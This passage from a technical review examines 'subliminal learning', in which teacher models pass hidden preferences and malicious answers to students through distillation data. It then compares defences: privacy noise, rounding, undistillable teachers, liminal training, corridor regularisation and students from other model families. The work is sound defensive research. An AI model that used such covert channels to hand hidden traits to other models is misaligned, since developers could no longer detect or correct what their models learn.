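The privacy budget ε adds up over outputs. A thousand outputs at 0.1 each total 100 nats, which doesn't protect a one-bit trait. More careful accounting gives smaller totals, but distillation uses so many outputs that the noise would still have to be enormous. In the earlier example with noise on the logits, the KL divergence between outputs with and without the trait is 1,283/2, or about 641 nats per position. Keeping the total below 1 nat over a million positions would require noise with a standard deviation of about 25,000. Logits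 usually differ by a few dozen at most, so that much noise would leave nothing useful in them.

Researchers who use differential privacy in distillation protect something much smaller, usually a single record in the training data. An early method was PATE, which Nicolas Papernot and collaborators introduced in 2016. It divides the private records among many teachers, which vote on the label for each new example. The method then adds noise to the vote counts and gives the student only the winning label. Each record can influence only one teacher, and so at most one vote per example. If 200 of 250 teachers vote for "cat", changing one vote or adding moderate noise is unlikely to change the result.

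In PATE, every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. Another approach adds the noise while training the teacher. The same guarantee then covers everything the teacher later produces, so the student can learn from any number of outputs without further loss of privacy. The loss of accuracy can still be large. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compares privately trained teachers of 3 billion parameters with students of 1 billion on assigning diagnosis codes to medical records. The table gives their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lower when codes are missed or wrongly assigned.

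| Privacy budget ε | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 0.289 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.330 |

Tightening the privacy budget from 6 to 2 lowered the student's score by about a third. The students matched or slightly beat their teachers, so the loss came from training the teacher privately and not from distillation.

Other methods add the noise later. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (2026) normalises the gradient on the student's outputs and then adds noise to it. This is close to adding noise to the soft label, because that gradient is largely the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. *DP-OPD* (2026) applies differential privacy to on-policy distillation, with a privacy budget of 2, a teacher of 774 million parameters and a student of 82 million. It adds noise to the student's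 weight updates and uses an ordinary frozen model as the teacher. The guarantee therefore covers the private texts used to train the student, but it doesn't limit what the student learns about the teacher, which influences every update.

Guarantees for single records generally offer little protection against hidden traits. If a preference comes from k training documents, its budget is kε. With ε = 2, ten documents allow the probabilities to differ by a factor of e²⁰, or 485 million. Tang and colleagues trained their bear-liking teachers on about 8,000 documents. A preference that comes from a system prompt isn't in the training records. PATE's vote would also pass on any preference that most of the teachers share, since it is designed to keep what they agree on.

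### Rounding the teacher's outputs

Rounding to steps of size Δ adds an error with a variance of about Δ²/12. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a trait raises logits near 20 by 0.01, the rounded value stays the same at most positions. At about one position in twelve, the shift pushes the logit past a rounding boundary and the rounded value rises by 0.125. The average rise is therefore still 0.01, provided the original logits fall at varied points between the steps.

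Rounding acts like noise that stays the same each time a query is repeated, if the arithmetic is reproducible. Repeating a query therefore doesn't average out the rounding error, but a trait that shifts the outputs of many queries still shows in their average.

Coarse rounding also removes less information than the shorter numbers suggest, because the model computes so many logits from each hidden state. If a developer sent only the sign of each of Llama 3 8B's 128,256 logits, each position could still convey up to about 26,000 bits, compared with a ceiling of 65,536 bits when the hidden state's 4,096 entries are 16-bit numbers. The lower figure comes from the counting argument behind Cover's theorem, which allows about 2^26,000 sign patterns for a hidden state of that size.

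### Rounding the student's weights

Published tests of precision concern the student's weights instead. In the masked-token experiments, Madl found that storing the student's weights in bfloat16 during training greatly reduced transfer. The probability of the masked token fell from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen. A further series of runs showed which part of the process had to be imprecise:

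| Student's training | Pythia | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| bfloat16 calculations, 32-bit stored weights | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 16-bit float calculations, 32-bit stored weights | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| bfloat16 stored weights, 32-bit optimizer | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| bfloat16 throughout | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The usual forms of mixed-precision training, shown in the second and third rows, gave no protection. Both calculate with low-precision numbers but keep a full-precision copy of the weights.

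The reason is probably that small updates disappear when the weights are stored with few digits. Near a weight of 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0005 apart. An update of 0.00001 rounds back to the old weight, so even a hundred of them change nothing. With 32-bit storage they add up to 0.001. A faint but consistent push would survive any amount of averaging, but it cannot accumulate if each update is rounded away. The same effect presumably slows ordinary learning.

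Madl's tests showed that low precision weakened the preference during training, rather than just hiding it during testing. A Pythia student trained at 32 bits gave the masked token a probability of 0.49 whether tested at 32 bits or in bfloat16, and one trained in bfloat16 gave it 0.035 either way. The original model's probability was only about 0.00007, so some of the preference still got through to the student trained in bfloat16.

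The protection didn't extend to sycophancy. The student's score for agreeing with false claims, where higher means more agreement, rose from −2.18 after 32-bit training to −1.39 after bfloat16 training. In four control students, the same change lowered the score by 2.3 to 3.7. Low precision also doesn't prevent transfer in every set-up. Hadley and Gultepe trained in bfloat16 with LoRA, and their students readily acquired animal preferences from number sequences. The small matrices that LoRA adds may be less affected by rounding because floating-point values lie closer together near zero.

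None of these experiments rounded only the logits sent to the student. The mixed-precision runs come closest, since such training normally computes the logits at low precision, and transfer in those runs was just as strong. That fits the averaging argument, but a direct test would have to vary the precision of the logits sent to the student while keeping the student's training the same.

Rounding the weights after training has less predictable effects, as the 4-bit results from Masud and Shefa showed. At 8 bits, their students' preference for pandas hardly changed, from about 55% to 57%. At 3 bits it fell to between 8% and 13%, but the original model's rate also fell, from 17% to 3%, which is a sign of general damage. When they rounded only the output layer to 3 bits, the students' preference dropped to about 42% while the original model stayed near 17%. Fine-tuning had not changed that layer,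 so the preference is stored elsewhere, but the layer's precision still affects how strongly the preference shows.

### Noise in the weights

Adding noise to a model's weights can strengthen or weaken a hidden preference. In the experiments where it strengthened transfer, Hadley and Gultepe used noise with a standard deviation equal to 10% of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma and 15% in Llama. These were the highest levels at which the models could still follow instructions, and in Llama they had to leave the attention weights free of noise. The results held across ten random seeds.

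The teacher and the student were copies of the same noisy model, so the noise changed which numbers the teacher wrote but didn't make the two models differ. The students also learned from sampled number lists, not soft labels. Adding noise to the teacher alone would create a mismatch between the models, which usually weakens transfer through number sequences, but Hadley and Gultepe didn't test that case.

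Masud and Shefa added random noise to student models that had already learned to prefer pandas. They matched the size of the noise in each layer to the rounding error from one of their 4-bit methods. The probability of naming pandas fell in all three draws of the noise, by 1 to 2 percentage points in one, 6 to 9 in another and 20 to 22 in the third. The rounding error had raised that probability by 12 to 16 points. Random noise is a poor defence because the developer can't know in advance how much of the preference a given draw will remove.

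### Teachers trained to be uninformative

A different approach is to train the teacher so that its soft labels contain little beyond the answer. Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, do this for image classifiers whose owners want to prevent copying. Let X be the image, Y its correct class and Ŷ a label sampled from the teacher's probabilities. The conditional mutual information is

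I(X; Ŷ | Y) = average of D(q_X ‖ s_Y)

where q_X is the teacher's distribution for one image and s_Y is its average distribution for all images of that class. The value is zero if every cat photograph gets the same soft label. A student then learns nothing from the differences between photographs, and Hinton's example of a 2 that looks slightly like a 3 would disappear.

Since a student can change the temperature, Ye and colleagues minimise the largest value over a range of temperatures, together with the usual classification loss. They tested seven distillation methods on eight teacher-student pairs. Their benchmark was a student trained without a teacher, using label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with a slightly softened one. The best distilled student did worse than this benchmark in all eight pairs, while every teacher protected by an earlier method could produce a student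 that beat it.

The margins were at most about a quarter of a percentage point. "Undistillable" here means that a copier gains nothing over training alone, though the student may still learn something from the teacher. Teachers kept their accuracy or improved slightly. For example, a ResNet-50 scored 78.7% on a standard 100-class dataset, compared with 77.8% after ordinary training. The main drawback is that the owner can't usefully distill the teacher either. The method also needs careful tuning, and one of its settings caused numerical failures when it was too high.

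Low conditional mutual information doesn't rule out a hidden message in the soft labels, because it measures only how much one sampled label reveals. In the coin-toss example, swapping the logits for "dog" and "truck" gives a value of only 0.01 bits, but anyone who sees the exact probabilities learns the whole bit. The measure also ignores anything that stays the same for every image of a class. A teacher that always gave "dog" a little extra probability on cat photographs could have a value of zero and still pass on that bias.

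Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to language models without retraining the teacher. They multiply its logits by a learned matrix before releasing them. To choose the matrix, they simulate distillation with their own student, aiming to keep the right answers likely while turning the student's gradient away from its usual direction. By the end, the gradient was about 102 degrees from that direction.

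On a set of competition mathematics problems, altering the logits lowered the teacher's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter student distilled in the standard way fell from 50.8% to 44.0%, below the 49.4% it reached without a teacher. The defence was weaker on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same student scored 71.7% with the altered logits, below its 73.1% with the original logits but still above its 68.4% without a teacher.

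Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by M can't increase the conditional mutual information, but it may not reduce it. Their M is the identity matrix plus a correction of rank 32. A matrix of this form usually has an inverse, in which case anyone who knew M could recover the original logits, apart from rounding errors. The defence therefore works mainly by making the information hard for gradient descent to use, while most of it remains in the outputs.

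No published study has tested whether noise or rounding blocks hidden traits. Even if they reduced each soft label to the teacher's answer alone, a strong preference might still get through, because strong preferences in Madl's experiments also passed through top tokens alone.

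## Can the student's training be changed so that it takes up less?

Adding noise to the teacher's outputs or rounding them weakens useful information as well as hidden information. A developer can instead leave the outputs intact and limit how the student changes during training. Some methods keep the whole student close to its starting point, and others block its movement in a direction linked to a particular trait.

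### Staying close to the original model

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested liminal training on five language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The loss is

L = L_CE + λ T² D(p₀‖q)

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the teacher's text. The second term penalizes the student for departing from the original model. In that term, p₀ is the original model's distribution at each position and q is the student's, both at temperature T = 2. The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. Each step requires an extra run of the original model but no second copy of it. The students trained with LoRA, so switching off LoRA's added matrices restores the original.

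The teachers' system prompts told them to love an animal. They wrote either number sequences or worked solutions to GSM8K problems, and the researchers removed any text that mentioned the animal. The table shows how ordinary training and training with the penalty changed each student, in percentage points. The preference is the probability of naming the animal, averaged over training because it often rose and then fell.

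| Student | Preference, from numbers | Preference, from solutions | GSM8K accuracy, from solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2 → +0.1 | +1.1 → 0.0 | +28.7 → +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.4 → +0.1 | +1.0 → −0.1 | +14.9 → +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1 → +0.1 | +0.3 → −0.1 | +12.5 → +13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.8 → +0.3 | +0.9 → +0.3 | +34.8 → +27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.2 → +0.5 | +13.3 → +4.1 | +23.9 → +25.4 |
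| Average | +3.0 → +0.2 | +3.3 → +0.9 | +23.0 → +22.2 |

These averages combine large increases with large decreases. In Qwen2.5-3B, number sequences from an eagle-loving teacher raised the preference for eagles by 51 points, while those from an elephant-loving teacher lowered the preference for elephants by 22. With the penalty, neither preference moved by more than 3 points. The penalty was least effective in Gemma, where worked solutions from a wolf-loving teacher still raised the preference for wolves from 3% to 23%, though ordinary training raised it to 57%.

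Applying the penalty only during the first pass worked about as well as letting it fade, but applying it only during the last pass blocked less of the trait and lowered accuracy more. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried rewording the prompts, which often left the transfer intact, and stopping training early, which did not prevent it. They also froze some of the student's layers, which reduced the transfer only partly and lowered accuracy further as more layers were frozen.

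They also tested the penalty on a trait that was visible in the data. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher wrote its solutions in French, and a small Qwen student trained on them answered English questions in French about 75% of the time. With the penalty, the rate stayed at 5.5%, the same as before training, and that figure partly reflects errors by the language detector. The student's accuracy rose from 29% to 52% with the penalty, compared with 59% after ordinary training. They could not reliably induce hidden misalignment in these models, so they have no results for the traits that would worry developers most.

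### When restrictions increase transfer

Restricting a student's training can also make it learn more of a hidden trait. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When they let all the weights change, the student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they used LoRA at rank 1, which allows each weight matrix to change in only one direction, the student named cats 87% of the time.

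An earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and absent with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak when they used the same learning rate for every rank, but it disappeared when they tuned the learning rate for each rank. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference once they used 500,000 different sequences, so developers can't rely on it to prevent this transfer.

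Penalising large weight changes had the same effect as using a low rank. With 10,000 sequences, a student at rank 256 barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with a suitable one it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised student at rank 8, or more so. The researchers suggest that a preference is a simple change that explains a little about every example. A student with more freedom can memorise the examples one by one, and a penalty makes that harder. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that students trained too long on sampled tokens learn the sampling noise.

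One study used a penalty on the weights, which favours small changes, and a preference may be one of the smallest changes that fits the data. The other used liminal training, which penalises changes in the student's predictions, including those the trait causes. Even so, a penalty on predictions increased transfer in one case. Feng and colleagues trained students on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has a setting, β, that controls how closely the student stays to the original model. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the hidden preference. In DPO, however, β is part of the loss on each pair rather than a separate term, so the result may not apply to liminal training.

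Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Their results therefore show how much a restriction can increase transfer, and a developer who tunes for the intended task may see less. If the restrictions work by preventing students from memorising noise, they should matter less with soft labels, which have no sampling noise. In the digit network with auxiliary logits, transfer was strongest at ranks 8 to 64 and weaker at lower and higher ranks.

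### Blocking one direction

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, propose a narrower restriction called corridor regularisation. Before training, the developer builds a scale for the trait. For owls, this means giving the original model a fixed set of questions about animals under system prompts that favour owls and under neutral ones, then recording the log-probabilities of fixed answers. From these the method calculates a list of weights, w, that best separates the owl prompts from the others. During training, the student's drift along this scale is

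d = w · (ℓ − ℓ₀)

where ℓ lists the student's current log-probabilities for the fixed answers, without any special system prompt, and ℓ₀ lists the original model's. The loss is

L = L_CE + λ [max(0, d − h)² + max(0, −h − d)²]

The student can drift between −h and h without penalty, and the penalty grows as it drifts further outside that range. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.05 and set h from the ordinary variation between questions. If h were 0.1, a drift of 0.05 would add nothing to the loss. A drift of 7.4, which ordinary training produced for owls in Qwen2.5-7B, would add about 2.7.

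The table shows how often Qwen students named the animal or gave a malicious answer after training on number sequences.

| Trait | Original model | Ordinary training | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

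Each figure for a trained student is an average of three runs, and the runs differed widely. For owls, the standard deviation after ordinary training was 16 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the owl preference transferred strongly, and the corridor reduced it from 17.8% to 0.6%.

The corridor lowered Qwen's accuracy at reproducing the teacher's numbers by less than 0.2 points, but lowered Llama's by about 4 points in the animal experiments. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at several strengths. It pushed malicious answers below the corridor's 6.4% only when it was strong enough to lower the same accuracy by about 12 points. However, this accuracy is a poor measure of useful learning. Ordinary students reproduced 99.9% of their training data, and a model can't predict randomly sampled numbers that well without memorising them, so some of the 12-point drop is probably lost memorisation.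 Liminal training lowered accuracy much less on GSM8K, where accuracy means solving new problems.

The developer has to know what to measure, though perhaps only roughly. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the animal labels before building the scale, the corridor still reduced the owl preference from 15.4% to 2.6% in a separate set of runs. A corridor along a random direction at right angles to the owl scale left it at 13.0%. Keeping the student's answers about animals stable may therefore be enough, even if the developer doesn't know which animal the teacher prefers. A joint corridor for owls and malicious answers suppressed both traits, but large sets of traits remain untested. The method would probably miss a behaviour with a trigger, such as answering in French after a female name, unless the test questions contained the trigger.

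Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues proposed in 2025, also requires the developer to know the trait. As Egan and colleagues describe it, the developer adds the system prompt that produces the trait to the student's training examples. Suppose the teacher is the original model with that prompt. A student that starts from the same model and receives the same prompt already makes the same predictions as the teacher, so the soft-label gradient qᵢ − pᵢ is zero and training does not build the trait into the weights. If the teacher has also learned a useful skill, the student can still learn that skill.

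When the trait is unknown, a developer could remove the direction that Egan and colleagues' method finds in several students. This worked even on a student whose task was not used to estimate the direction. Removing several times too much brought the preference back and damaged performance, so the developer has to identify the trait first and then test for it while adjusting how much to remove.

### Choosing a student from another family

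A developer might also avoid students that resemble the teacher. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models each write 40,000 number sequences with a hidden trait, then trained students from all three families on each set. A Gemma student named owls 29.3% of the time after training on Gemma's numbers, but only 2.1% after Qwen's and 1.5% after Llama's. A Qwen student gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time after learning from another Qwen model, and at most 0.4% of the time after learning from Llama or Gemma.

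These low rates came from data chosen to favour transfer. For each student, Liu and colleagues had kept the 10,000 sequences that its original model ranked as most typical of the trait. They then updated the selection during training. After most passes, they replaced 3,000 sequences with those that the partly trained student ranked as most typical. When the teacher and student were both Qwen models, the student's preference for owls was 96.1% with this method, compared with 1.7% with random replacements. When the two came from different families, the gain over random replacements was only 0.4 to 3.8 points.

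Number sequences are an especially favourable case for this defence. Feng and colleagues describe "phantom transfer", in which a teacher's preference does pass between model families. The teacher answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove every recognised reference to the preference. Later investigators traced the transfer to subtle cues in the wording that people and language models could often find. Any student that understands the language can learn from such cues.

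With soft labels, the choice of model family may give no protection. Ordinary distillation matches probabilities token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary. The soft-label experiments by Madl and by Tang and colleagues showed that preferences often pass between independently trained models that share a vocabulary. A student with a different vocabulary would avoid this route, but it couldn't use the soft labels without some conversion between the vocabularies.

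### Which methods suit soft labels?

Most of these tests used sampled text. The table compares the methods, with results for soft labels in a separate column.

| Method | Must the trait be known? | Transfer from sampled text | Transfer from soft labels | Useful learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liminal training | No | Much lower in most models | Slightly lower in digit networks | 0.8 points of maths accuracy on average, 7.3 in Llama |
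| Corridor regularisation | Yes, at least roughly | Much lower | Untested | Little in Qwen, about 4 points in Llama |
| Removing the trait's gradient (Kitkana and Arora) | Yes | Untested | At chance in digit networks | None measured |
| Removing a direction shared by several students | No, but the developer must then identify it | Suppressed | Untested | Almost none |
| Student from another family | No | Very low through numbers | Still strong when vocabularies match | Direct use of soft labels if vocabularies differ |

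Developers can also store the student's weights at low precision or edit its unembedding matrix, but both measures worked mainly against preferences for single tokens.

The algebra suggests why liminal training may be less effective with soft labels. If the penalty and the distillation loss use the same temperature, their sum is lowest when the student matches

(p + λp₀) / (1 + λ)

where p is the teacher's distribution and p₀ the original model's. The penalty therefore amounts to blending the teacher's soft labels with the original model's. Suppose a trait raises a token's probability from 1.0% to 1.1%. With λ = 1, the student's target is 1.05%, and as λ falls to zero the target returns to 1.1%. Digit students did largely catch up as the penalty faded. Sampled text has the same blended target on average, so the formula doesn't explain why the language-model students failed to catch up. Yanagisawa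 and colleagues did not identify the reason either.

A constant penalty would keep the target blended, but it would shrink useful lessons in the same proportion as the trait. Some lessons can survive being shrunk. If the teacher gives the right next step a probability of 0.9 and the original model gives it 0.1, the blend with λ = 0.5 still gives it 0.63, which makes it the most likely step. This may be why maths accuracy recovered before much of the trait returned when Yanagisawa and colleagues weakened a constant penalty. In the French experiment, however, accuracy reached only 38% with a constant penalty of λ = 1, compared with 52% when the penalty faded.

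The corridor regularisation penalty can be added unchanged to a soft-label loss, and it doesn't blend the targets. In the closest test, Kitkana and Arora removed the digit gradient. This worked, but their students had thousands of other ways to fit three meaningless logits. A language-model student that matches the probability of "owl" directly has less freedom, because the soft labels reward the same change that the corridor penalises. The developer would probably have to remove the trait's own words from the loss as well.
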